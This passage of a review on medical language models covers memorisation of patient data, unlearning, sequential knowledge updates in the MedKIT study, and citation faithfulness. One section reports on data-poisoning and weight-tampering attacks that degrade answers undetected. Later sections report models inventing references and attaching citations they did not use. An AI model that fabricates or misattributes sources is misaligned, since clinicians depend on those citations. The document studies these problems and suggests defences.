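Removing identifying details before training, as ChatDoctor's developers did, would prevent much of this, but probably not all of it. Li and colleagues read 200 outputs that overlapped with the records and found 30 identifying items that their detection software had missed, most of which gave only the patient's sex. They also found 98 other sensitive details, including histories of alcohol or drug use and family circumstances. Someone who knows the patient can identify them from such details, even without a name.

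Stopping training early doesn't reliably prevent memorisation, which had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the records, while diagnoses kept improving until the seventh. Later training on other material doesn't erase the memorised text either. Meditron-7B had memorised passages from clinical guidelines during continued pretraining. When given 500 tokens of each text, it still reproduced about 93% of the passages it had reproduced before being fine-tuned on exam questions. When given 50 tokens, it still reproduced about 79%.

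Memorising guidelines can be useful, and a long verbatim match is one of the few ways to link an answer from a model's weights to a particular document. But much of what Meditron memorised was not medical. The researchers read 400 matches between its output and the guidelines, and 192 were the same website disclaimer.

### Removing one patient's dialogue

Suppose a patient whose conversation is in ChatDoctor's training file asks the developers to delete it. The developers erased the names, so they may need the patient's original question to find the conversation. They can then delete the row and repeat the fine-tuning, as they would to correct an error such as a wrong dose, but in either case this would not remove anything the base model had already learned. The developers also cannot recall copies of the file or the model that other people have downloaded.

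Retraining is nevertheless the standard for judging other methods. *REMEDI* (Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues, 2026) defines a deletion as successful if the resulting model behaves like one trained without the record. The paper tests this with a membership inference attack, in which a program tries to tell deleted records from records the model never saw, based on how well the model predicts each. After a perfect deletion, the program would be right about half the time, the same as guessing. The paper reports a trade-off in existing methods between deleting records and keeping the model useful.

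These faster methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust the trained model instead of starting again. One of them, GradDiff, minimises

−L(records to forget) + L(records to keep)

where L is the total that ordinary training tries to lower. The minus sign makes the unwanted text less likely. However, L has no upper limit, so the program can go on lowering this expression by making the text ever less likely, until the model writes nonsense.

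In *AMNESIA*, Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3-8B on 8,820 published patient notes and questions about them, then used four unlearning methods to remove between 5% and 25% of the patients. Two methods, RMU and SimNPO, kept the model useful but made it forget very little. A third, KL-Min, scored over 0.9 out of 1 for forgetting, but only because the model repeated the same tokens over and over. GradDiff did best when removing up to 15% of the patients but collapsed at 20%. Even when GradDiff removed just 5%, the model's answers to factual questions contained 14.3% of the disease-related terms from the notes it was meant to forget, the same share as with RMU and SimNPO.

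Even when a method seemed to work, it had sometimes only suppressed the answers to the questions used in the unlearning, and new questions about the same patients still revealed the information. Davoudi and colleagues warn that relying on these methods to fulfil a deletion request would create "a false sense of privacy compliance".

Deleting the data of many patients with one disease can also worsen a model's performance on the remaining patients with that disease. As RMU or SimNPO removed more cancer patients, the model's score on the remaining cancer patients fell from about 0.83 to 0.37, while its score on patients with other diseases stayed above 0.9. The largest deletion was extreme, covering 2,205 of the 2,669 cancer patients. For rare diseases, deleting far fewer patients could matter, and *GRIN+* (2026) warns that approximate deletion may remove features a model needs to diagnose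 these diseases. The smallest deletion in *AMNESIA* covered 441 patients, so the paper provides little evidence about how well a method would remove just one.

### Deleting a record from a database

A drug database like RagPULSE's need not contain patient data, but a collection of past consultations does. To delete a consultation, an administrator removes the record and its vector from the search index. Some search software only hides a deleted item until the next clean-up, so the administrator has to check that the clean-up has run. The consultation may also be in backups, temporary copies that speed up searches, and copies developers made for testing.

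Deleting a patient's data from the logs that auditors rely on is harder. If the program ever retrieved the patient's consultation, the log may contain a full copy. Even a system that searches only drug records logs what patients type. An operator could store this text separately from the rest of the log, set a date for its removal, and delete it earlier on request. The log would still show which record the program used and when someone deleted the text, but an auditor could no longer check the answer against it.

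Removing every copy of a consultation is tedious, but the administrator can list the places where copies should be and search each one for a distinctive phrase. The administrator can't search a model's weights this way. If the developers have trained a model on the logs, deleting the logs won't remove the consultation from the model, and they face the same problem as ChatDoctor's developers.

### When the training text itself is false

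Auditors also have to consider false claims that someone planted in the training text. A very small amount of false text can make a model's medical answers less reliable without lowering its test scores, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, which reports on *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* found that changing a small share of a model's weights can have a similar effect.

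A good exam score is no evidence that a model's training text was clean or that nobody has tampered with its weights. To check the text, an auditor needs a record of where each part came from and has to compare the model's answers on high-risk subjects, such as doses and drug interactions, with a trusted reference. To check the weights, the auditor can compute a checksum, a short code that changes if any weight does, and compare it with the checksum of the version the hospital approved.

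## Adding new cancer findings to existing models

The MedEditBench results come from single corrections, but a hospital's model would need new corrections every week, and each could disturb earlier ones. In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) tested sequences of updates with real findings from cancer research. They gave the same findings to the same models through editing, further training and retrieval, so their results compare the three methods directly.

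### The findings, models and methods

The findings come from HemOnc.org, which *MedBrowseComp* (Chen, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) describes as the largest free wiki on cancer and blood diseases. Oncologists maintain it weekly. Each entry compares two treatments for one condition, at one stage of care, on one outcome such as survival.

Thede and colleagues took a copy from March 2026 and turned it into 6,196 findings. Each finding is that one treatment is superior to, inferior to or no different from another, and is accompanied by the study's abstract and date. For the experiments, they used 283 findings from 2025 onward, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training, and added them in order of publication in 48 weekly batches. They left out findings on which studies disagreed, so the task was simpler than it would be in a hospital.

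The five models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen-3-4B and two medical models, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B and MedGemma-4B. They have four or eight billion weights, which is small by current standards. Each model went through 12 methods:

- Three methods continued the model's training with LoRA. O-LoRA tries to keep new changes from overlapping with old ones, SEEKR also repeats earlier examples, and LoRA-Merge does neither.
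- Six were editing methods. MEMIT and AlphaEdit rewrite the model's weights. GRACE, WISE and MEMOIR add a memory, and IKE puts examples of earlier edits into the prompt.
- Three used retrieval, by keyword (BM25), by embedding, or with an "agentic" procedure in which the model writes its own query and can search a second time. The collection started with all the older abstracts and grew every week, and the basic searches supplied the top three.

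### One myeloma finding, asked five ways

One of the findings is about multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. It compares observation (no further treatment for now) with ITd (a combination of ixazomib, thalidomide and dexamethasone) on progression-free survival, the time until the disease gets worse or the patient dies. The finding probably comes from the British trial ACCoRd, which gave ixazomib to patients whose myeloma had returned. *The role of ixazomib as an augmented conditioning therapy* (Striha, Ashcroft and colleagues, 2018) sets out the plan for that trial.

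Thede and colleagues print the questions for this finding but not the answer. If observation turned out to be inferior, an updated model should respond like this:

| Question | Task | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Rate observation against ITd as superior, inferior or no different | Inferior |
| Paraphrase | The same, in other words | Inferior |
| Reversed | Rate ITd against observation | Superior |
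| Written comparison | Summarise in free text how the two compare | ITd holds the disease back for longer |
| Recommendation | Describe a treatment for this stage of myeloma, with drugs, doses and timing | Anything consistent with ITd being better |

A sixth question, on a different condition, usually from the same group of cancers, tests whether the model's other knowledge has survived.

The paper classifies the written comparison as a test of reasoning, but it requires little more than restating the original answer as a sentence. The recommendation is much harder because the question names neither treatment, so the model has to recall the finding unprompted. It's also a less certain test, because a doctor may know of a third treatment that is better than both, and a model that recommends it isn't wrong.

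GPT-4o scored the free-text answers from 1 to 5, and Thede and colleagues converted these scores to a 0–100% scale. Before any updates, the models averaged 67% on written comparisons and 47% on recommendations, partly because vague but plausible answers get middling scores. On the original multiple-choice question, they averaged 35%, about the same as guessing.

### Recalling a finding and using it

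In the text of the paper, further training gains 49 percentage points on the original question, 36 on paraphrases and 19 on reversals. The paper's detailed results give higher averages of 59, 47 and 24, and the text's figures are close to those of LoRA-Merge alone, the weakest of the three training methods. The drop from one kind of question to the next is much the same either way. The table below uses the detailed results, averaged over the five models:

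| Method | Original | Paraphrase | Reversed | Written comparison | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training (average of three) | +59 | +47 | +24 | −2 | −1 |
| MEMOIR | +60 | +51 | +14 | −1 | −2 |
| IKE | +51 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| GRACE | +46 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT | +21 | +12 | −5 | −59 | −19 |
| WISE | +14 | +7 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| AlphaEdit | −10 | −17 | −18 | −59 | −21 |
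| Keyword retrieval | +11 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Embedding retrieval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After further training, a model usually chose "inferior" when asked about observation and ITd, even when the question was reworded. But its written comparisons and recommendations were no better than before. A hospital that tested the update only with multiple-choice questions would wrongly conclude that it had worked.

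The gain on reversals is also less impressive than it looks, because 43% of the findings in the full dataset are "no difference", and reversing the treatments doesn't change that answer. Further training brought the score on reversals to about 64%, but if the findings from 2025 onward have the same mix and the models got all the "no difference" ones right, they got only about 36% of the others right. So they may often have learned which label goes with a pair of treatments without learning which treatment is better.

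MEMOIR, the best editing method, matched further training on the original question and on paraphrases but did worse on reversals. GRACE and IKE improved a lot on the original question but almost not at all when the wording changed, probably because they failed to match the new wording to the stored correction. Doctors won't phrase a question exactly as the editor did, so they would rarely see a correction made with either method.

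Thede and colleagues trained a model directly on reversed questions using DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but this did not close the gap and gained less than LoRA-Merge. The gap also appears outside cancer. In a test with changed facts from Wikidata, a public database of general knowledge, SEEKR gained 42 points on the facts themselves and 20 on paraphrases, but lost 2 on questions that combined several facts.

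### How later updates damaged earlier ones

*Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) distinguishes two ways that sequential updates can damage a model. A later update can overwrite an earlier one, or the model's general abilities can decline.

To measure the overwriting, Thede and colleagues set aside two findings from each weekly batch and retested the models on this growing pool every second week, using only multiple-choice questions. The three training methods had raised scores on new findings by 39 to 51 points, but lost 20 to 30 of those points on earlier findings. Scores on the earlier findings were still 16 to 30 points above where they had started. MEMOIR lost about 30 of its 47 points. GRACE kept its entire gain, but that gain averaged only 11 points across the differently worded questions.

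SEEKR preserved earlier findings better than the other training methods did, scoring 30 points higher on them than at the start. It could store up to 200 examples to repeat, which is a lot for a stream of 283 findings. A model that had to keep up with thousands of findings would need a far larger store or would repeat each one less often. Repeating one finding also does little to preserve another, because most findings are unrelated.

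These averages don't show whether a model retains a year-old update less well than one from last month. *ForgetBench* (2026) identifies the same problem in existing tests of editing and proposes tracking each edit over time. This matters to hospitals, which would want to know when to retest a correction.

MEMIT and AlphaEdit did by far the most damage to other knowledge. Scores on the questions about other conditions fell by 27 points with MEMIT and 38 with AlphaEdit. On broader tests of competence, including factual knowledge and reasoning, the models lost 36% of their original performance with MEMIT, 79% with AlphaEdit and about 4% to 5% with further training. In MedEditBench, AlphaEdit preserved 87% of unrelated answers after a single edit, so the harm seems to build up. Thede and colleagues saw it grow over the weeks, as scores on free-text questions fell further below the starting point.

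Making the edits all at once may avoid some of this. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) compared 10,000 edits made one after another with the same number made together, and only the joint edits stayed effective. A developer could therefore keep the original model and apply the whole list of corrections to a fresh copy each time the list grows. Newer editing methods may also work better for sequential edits. *MedKIT* did not include ULTRAEDIT or RLEDIT. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tested both over 20,000 edits and found that early edits can make later ones more stable. Even a stable edit is of limited use, though, if the model can repeat the new fact but not apply it.

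Further training left other cancer knowledge almost unchanged in four of the five models. The fifth, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, lost 21 to 31 points on the questions about other conditions and 9 to 22 on written comparisons. Both tests require free-text answers, so this model may have become worse at writing full answers after training on short ones, as happened in Shi and colleagues' experiment. Whatever the cause, a training method that is safe for one model may not be safe for a related medical model.

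With retrieval, scores on the questions about other conditions stayed within about a point of where they began.

### What happened with the right evidence in the prompt

Keyword retrieval gained only 11 points on the original question. To find out why, Thede and colleagues skipped the search and put the correct evidence directly into the prompt. One version of the prompt apparently supplied the finding itself, and the other supplied the study's abstract, which the model had to interpret.

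| | Original | Paraphrase | Reversed | Written comparison | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain with the finding in the prompt | +60 | +53 | +16 | +20 | +34 |
| Gain with the abstract in the prompt | +28 | +19 | +23 | +19 | +40 |
| Keyword search had the right abstract in its top three | 40% | 49% | 40% | 32% | 0% |
| Gain with keyword search | +11 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

The paper summarizes the gains from supplied evidence as 20 to 50 points. According to an appendix, this evidence brings no strong gains on free-text questions, but the detailed results show average gains of 19 to 40 points on them. Further training did not improve performance on these questions. So the small models could use a new finding in a written answer, as long as it was supplied to them.

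The control made the task easier because an abstract about observation and ITd names both treatments, which the ordinary recommendation question doesn't, and a model can simply describe the one that did better. GPT-4o's score measures only whether the recommendation fits the finding, not whether the doses are right or the treatment is safe for the patient.

Even with the right abstract, the models answered only about 63% of the original questions correctly. They had to work out from the trial's results which of the two treatments had done better on the stated outcome, and small models often fail at this. When given the finding itself, they scored about 95%, but they did much worse on questions that reversed the comparison. They may have copied the label from the prompt without reversing it. A retrieval system for models of this size might therefore do better with a short, clear statement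 of each finding next to the abstract.

Search failures explain the result on the original question fairly well. If the right abstract adds 28 points and the search finds it 40% of the time, the expected gain is 0.40 × 28, or about 11 points, which is what keyword retrieval achieved. The same calculation predicts gains of about 9 points on paraphrases and on reversals, and 6 on written comparisons, but the actual gains there were close to zero. Thede and colleagues attribute the loss on paraphrases to a search that is sensitive to wording, which doesn't fit their own figures, because the search found the right abstract more often for paraphrases than for the original question. The two wrong abstracts in the top three could have confused the models, but they should have done so on the original question too. Something in the set-up may have kept the retrieved text from helping, and I would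 not read these near-zero gains as a limit of retrieval in general.

In searches for recommendations, keyword search never had the right abstract in its top three results, and embedding search had it 3% of the time. The question contains only the condition and the stage of care, and the full dataset averages almost ten findings per combination, so even a search that returned three relevant abstracts would often miss the one being tested. HemOnc.org stores the condition and the stage of care as separate fields, so a program could look up every finding for that combination, much as BenTsao did with its records.

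The agentic procedure found the right evidence more often than a single search but brought little improvement. It often returned a trial of the right drug or disease in the wrong setting, such as cancer that had spread when the question was about treatment after surgery. In other cases it found the right trial, but the model failed to match the results to the two treatments in the question.

### How well the automatic judge matched clinicians

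The results for written comparisons and recommendations depend on GPT-4o's scores, so Thede and colleagues had two clinicians score 100 answers using the same instructions. On written comparisons, GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the clinicians' average, compared with 0.76 between the two clinicians. On recommendations, the figures were 0.64 and 0.62. GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, although the average of two people's scores is easier to match than one person's.

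On the five-point scale, when the clinicians gave the same score, GPT-4o was off by 0.31 points on written comparisons and 0.43 on recommendations. When the clinicians differed, it was off by 1.82 points on comparisons and 1.32 on recommendations. Its largest errors were therefore on answers that are hard for anyone to score. It was weaker at identifying which treatment a recommendation favoured. It agreed with the clinicians 51% of the time, while the clinicians agreed with each other 62% of the time.

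This reasonably supports the large differences in the results, such as the 40 points gained with an abstract, but not differences of a point or two. All 100 answers came from the unedited Qwen-3-4B, so the check provides little evidence of how GPT-4o scores the damaged prose of a badly edited model. The paper also calls the clinicians independent, but its checklist attributes the scoring to coauthors.

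### What the updates cost

The main experiments took about 7,200 hours on A100 chips, and tuning the methods took another 1,000. A hospital would run one method on one model, so it would need far less computing time. Adding a finding to a search index takes almost no time, while WISE needed more than 100 seconds for each finding.

Answering questions soon takes more time than updating the model. Methods that work with vLLM, a program for running language models efficiently, answered a full set of test questions about one finding in roughly 2 to 10 seconds. These methods include further training and retrieval, which was among the slower of them because the abstracts make the prompt longer. GRACE, WISE and MEMOIR don't work with vLLM and took roughly 100 to 500 seconds. The best editing method in *MedKIT* is currently one of the slowest to use, though better software could narrow the difference.

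### Larger models and better search

Thede and colleagues did not edit or train any model with more than eight billion weights, so it is still unknown how well a larger model would apply a finding added to its weights. When they gave Claude Opus 4.1 the correct evidence, it used that evidence better than Llama-3.1-8B did. On the multiple-choice questions, though, giving Llama the correct evidence instead of relying on search improved scores more than replacing Llama with Opus did. Zeng and colleagues' results also suggest that strong models can usually apply an update they have been given.

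Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, tested larger models on facts about invented drugs and diseases. GPT-5.2 alone got 21% of the four-option questions right, about the same as guessing. It got 100% when a program looked up the exact fact in a database. On well-known facts, the lookup added nothing because the models already answered every question correctly. Both authors work for the company behind the database, and the questions suited the database very well, since a simple lookup with no language model also scored 100%. The experiment shows that a large model will use an unfamiliar fact when the search is perfect, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a recommendation that never names the drug.

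Models can sometimes infer recent facts without being taught them. In the same study, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked models which drug treats a given condition, using 13 drugs approved in 2026, and the models were right about 84% of the time without any lookup. Drug names often contain a syllable that indicates the type of drug, so the models could work out many of the answers. They can't do this for most of the findings in *MedKIT*, because a drug's name doesn't reveal whether the drug beat another treatment in a trial.

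Better search looks achievable. The embedding model in *MedKIT* was a weak choice, and *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes* (2026) also found it weaker than keyword search on patients' notes. Adding a second model to re-sort the results, as Sultana and colleagues did, can help more. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) tested this on papers about a slime mould. Such a model raised the ranking score of keyword search from 0.59 to 0.71, where 1 means the right evidence always comes first. A smaller model made the order worse, so developers need to test re-sorting on their own collection.

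Models can also learn to search. *DEEPMED* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to search the web and read pages over several rounds. On two hard sets of medical questions, the model's scores rose from 12.8% to 26.8% and from 22.4% to 36.1%. Some of that gain may come from the medical questions in its training rather than from searching. The training also had to discourage the model from continuing to search after it had enough evidence, because it often kept checking the same wrong answer.

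Long chains of searches were still difficult for leading systems in May 2025, when Chen and colleagues tested them on questions built from HemOnc.org. One question starts from a clinical trial and ends with the share price of a drug's maker on the day of an approval. The best system, OpenAI's o3 with its "deep research" tool, got 25.5 of 50 points, while o3 with ordinary search got 19. Newer systems are much stronger, but *MedProbeBench* (2026), which had models write clinical guidelines, found that they still had trouble basing their statements on reliable evidence, especially about treatment.

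Retrieval can also be combined with changes to the model's behaviour. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes a method that retrieves the relevant update and then lowers the probability of the words the model would have used from memory. For meltrapine, this would mean finding the record with 20 mg and making "40" less likely as the next word. On three tests of general facts, the method did better than other ways of making long series of edits. If the search returned an outdated record, however, the method could suppress a correct answer from the model's weights.

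## Whether cited sources support medical answers

One of the main reasons to choose a retrieval system is that it can show a source beside each statement. Suppose a doctor reads "The maximum dose of meltrapine is 20 mg a day" next to a link to a drug record. The doctor will probably assume that the record exists, that it gives a maximum of 20 mg, and that the model took the figure from it. Any of these assumptions could be wrong, so each needs its own test.

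### Whether the source exists

The easiest check is whether a cited source exists, because a person or program only has to open the link or search for the title. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models often invented or misattributed references when asked about orthopaedic guidelines.

Products that retrieve their sources can do much better. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence returned for 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated (*Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*). OpenEvidence returned about 33 citations per prompt, far more than a busy doctor will open.

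Models can still invent references when they use retrieval. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, two older models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, received 16 retrieved passages with each question but still cited works that were not among them. These works made up 11% of GPT-4o's references and 35% of Llama's. Annotators searched for a sample of them and could not verify the existence of 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's.

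*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that read patient records, measures what share of the record identifiers in a report also appear in the evidence retrieved during the same run. An operator could run this check on every answer and hold back any that cites a record the search never returned. But a record can pass this check and still be irrelevant to the statement it is cited for.

### Whether the source supports the statement

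To check support, someone has to read the source and compare it with the statement. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, automated this with a program called SourceCheckup. (The team included all three ClashEval researchers.)

Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes an earlier version of the program, which generated questions from the Mayo Clinic's pages for patients, UpToDate's articles for clinicians, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. The program collected a model's answer and links, split the answer into single statements, and had GPT-4 compare each statement with the sources. A statement passed if any source in the same answer supported it, even if the model had cited that source for something else. An answer counted as fully supported only if every statement passed.

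Physicians also reviewed hundreds of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with their consensus more often than the physicians agreed with each other. This level of agreement is good enough for comparing averages, but a doctor who relies on a particular statement should still read the source.

The published version covered seven models, 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their cited sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements and nearly half of answers were not fully supported. In the earlier version, four of the five models often gave links that didn't work, and only about 10% of Gemini Pro's answers were fully supported. The fifth model, GPT-4 with web search, gave working links, but up to 30% of its statements lacked support.

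Unsupported statements seem to cluster in certain answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), but about half of the answers were. Some kinds of question must therefore be much harder to answer with supporting sources than others, unless most answers contained only two statements. In the earlier version, GPT-4 with web search fully supported only 30% of its answers to questions based on the Reddit forum, which most resemble what patients ask.

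A statement can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. In one case, GPT-4 recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, an older type that sends current in one direction. The source discussed only biphasic machines, which send current in both directions and use less of it. The figure may well be right for monophasic machines, but the source doesn't confirm it. In another case, the source contradicted the answer. GPT-4 wrote that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but the cited paper found no support for assuming that each criterion has an equal impact.

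These models are old, so their percentages are not a reliable guide to current products, but the cases still show what a checker should look for. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) lists details that an answer must preserve, including whether the finding was positive or negative, whom it concerned, under what conditions, in what quantity and how certain it was. For example, if the meltrapine record gives 20 mg for adults with healthy kidneys, it doesn't support that dose for a patient with kidney failure.

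A statement can also have less support than its citations suggest. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) does not count a follow-up report or subgroup analysis of a trial as independent evidence, so three papers on one trial count as one piece of evidence. A source can also support a statement without being suitable. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats the source's date, study design and population as a separate question from support. For example, the old meltrapine leaflet fully supports an answer of 40 mg, but it is out of date.

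### Where evidence gets lost between search and answer

SourceCheckup starts from the finished answer, so it can't show whether a bad citation resulted from a bad search. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, 18 medical experts checked the evidence at every step from search to answer, making 80,482 judgments on 200 questions. Half of the questions came from patients and half were in the style of licensing exams. Each question had a list of facts that an adequate answer must contain, with 1,924 facts across all questions. A retrieved passage counted as relevant if it contained at least part of one of these facts.

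| Step | Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Retrieved passages that were relevant | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Finding | Essential facts covered by the retrieved passages | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| Selecting | Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Selecting | Relevant passages that the model cited | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| Selecting | Essential facts covered by the cited passages | 30.6% | 22.1% |
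| Writing | Answers free of factual errors, without retrieval | 68.0% | 39.5% |
| Writing | Answers free of factual errors, with retrieval | 62.0% | 38.5% |

For 31% of questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. The search compared texts by embedding, so it could return a passage that shared a question's topic but didn't help answer it. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

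The models then chose poorly from the passages available to them. GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used 400 mg but had not examined which dose was safe. Statements that cited irrelevant passages were also less often factual than those that cited relevant ones. The rates were 85.3% and 94.0% for Llama, while the gap for GPT-4o was only two percentage points.

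Retrieval could also make a model omit facts it would otherwise have included. When the search had not found an essential fact, Llama's score for covering it fell from 46.7% without retrieval to 39.4% with retrieval. The model seems to have limited itself to the retrieved passages even when they were incomplete. Checking the citations won't reveal such an omission, because a missing fact, such as a contraindication, has no citation.

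A passage could support the sentence that cited it and still count as irrelevant if the fact was not on the essential list, so the 41% and 43% are not rates of support like SourceCheckup's. The experts also agreed only moderately on whether statements were factual.

The researchers then tried two repairs. First, the model wrote an answer from memory, which the program used as the search query. Second, a filter trained on the experts' judgments removed irrelevant passages. Together, these repairs beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models tested. Even so, 36.3% of the passages that Llama cited in a new set of cases were irrelevant. The strongest model, GPT-5.4, scored 2.6 points lower on medical questions with ordinary retrieval than with none, and about one point lower with the repairs. For such a model, retrieval on established medicine would mainly help readers check the answers, and they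 would need better citations to do that.

### What evaluations of OpenEvidence have measured

OpenEvidence helped run *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, the study in which physicians preferred it to three general models. The researchers had no affiliation with the company, but OpenEvidence supplied the questions from its own users, ran the survey and paid the 149 physicians. It had emailed 12,000 physicians, so the participants may not be typical.

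The study randomly assigned about a third of the physicians to see citations and the rest to see only the text. These are OpenEvidence's margins, meaning the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost:

| Quality rated | Text only | Text with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +25 | +36 |
| Source quality | +39 | +59 |
| Ease of verifying | +26 | +60 |

The margin for accuracy was 11 points wider when citations were shown, although showing them can't make a text more accurate. Some of that difference could be chance. Some physicians may have used the citations to check facts, but they spent a median of 127 seconds on each comparison, which included reading two answers and giving five ratings. It seems more likely that visible citations made the answers more convincing. Physicians also hardly agreed on which answer was easier to verify (a kappa of 0.09, where 0 is chance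 and 1 is perfect agreement). These ratings are evidence of what physicians prefer, but they are weak evidence of whether the sources support the statements.

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about the answers themselves. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, GPT-5 scored 96.2% on exam questions, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence, and 97.0% on a test of agreement with clinicians, compared with 74.3%. The version published in June 2026 added 100 real clinical questions rated by physicians. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and that the general models had seen the benchmark questions in training. The researchers stand by their results.

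None of this measures how often OpenEvidence's citations support its statements, a question Lotan and colleagues explicitly left out. In *Promise or Precaution*, a small study by clinicians in six countries, OpenEvidence did well on accuracy but scored lower, at 75%, for argument and evidence. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a post on a librarians' blog, describes a pharmacy-journal article that demonstrated errors in how OpenEvidence summarises its sources. The post gives no error rate. A hospital considering the product would have to measure how often the citations support the answers, using a sample of its own doctors' questions.

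### Whether the model used the source

A model can write an answer from memory and then attach a source that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation. It counts a citation as faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. For example, a model might state from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cite a document that confirms it. The reader would see the same sentence and link if the model had taken the fact from the document, so reading the source can't show whether the model used it.

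Experimenters therefore change the documents and check whether the citations change. Wallat and colleagues copied a phrase from an answer by the model Command R+ into a different document and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 57% of cases when it was a relevant document the model had not cited before, and in 12% when it was a randomly chosen one.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a smaller model and added a control run without the planted words. In one example, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary. This happened for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and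 for 3% on a set based on web pages. Three versions of the model trained to search, with rewards for correct answers, did no better overall, so training for accuracy evidently doesn't teach a model to cite the passage it used.

The planted words make the wrong passage look a little more relevant, and a changed citation doesn't prove that the answer came from memory. The model may have used the information about Ledger in the right article and then cited the wrong one. The experiments also used general questions, so the rates in medicine could be quite different.

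For a more direct test, the pharmacist could change meltrapine's maximum from 20 mg to 15 mg in a test copy of the hospital's database and ask again. If the answer changes to 15 mg, the record affected it. If it stays at 20 mg, the model was relying on its weights or on another document. But the result applies only to the altered record, and the olanzapine example showed that a model may follow one wrong dose and ignore another. Removing the record is also inconclusive when the weights contain the same dose, because the answer will stay the same even if the model had been using the record. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) tries to avoid these problems by studying how a model produces citations internally.

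A doctor who only wants to confirm a dose can check that the cited record supports it, without knowing whether the model used the record. A pharmacist who has to correct the system needs to know, because changing the record may not change the answer. If the model writes 20 mg from what it learned in training and only attaches the record as a citation, it may still write 20 mg after the record changes, and the answer would then cite a source that contradicts it.

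### Tracing an answer to the training text

When a model answers from its weights, an auditor with access to its training text can search that text for the answer's wording. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this across trillions of tokens. The system finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training text, then uses BM25 to rank the documents that contain them (*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, 2026).

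The search is fast because it uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text, sorted by the words that begin there, so all copies of a phrase are side by side. To find "the maximum daily dose of meltrapine", the program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Searching three trillion positions takes about 42 steps.

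Matching an answer to its source in the training data requires the complete training text, which few developers release. ChatDoctor's dialogues are public, but an auditor who finds no match there can't search the earlier training text of LLaMA, the model ChatDoctor was built on. Rewording also defeats exact matching. In one experiment, renaming the variables in computer code broke the matches into short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. Replacing a drug's generic name with a brand name could break up matches in medical text in the same way.

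Even a perfect match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. The search doesn't use the model's weights, so it would return the same documents if a different model, or a person, had written the sentence. In the earlier example with 90 old documents and 10 new ones, a perfectly trained model gave meltrapine's old dose with a probability of 0.900. Training without one of the old documents would have lowered that probability only to 89/99, or 0.899, even though the auditor could find that document word for word in the training text.

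Influence methods try to estimate this effect. They ask how much worse the model would predict the answer if one example had been missing from its training:

change in loss ≈ (1/n) · g_answerᵀ H⁻¹ g_example

Here n is the number of training examples. Each g is a gradient, a list of how the loss on the answer or on the example changes with each weight. H describes how those gradients change as the weights move. A large positive result means the example made the answer more likely. The auditor needs the weights, the training examples and a lot of computing power. For a model with seven billion weights, H would have about 49 billion billion entries, so programs have to approximate it.

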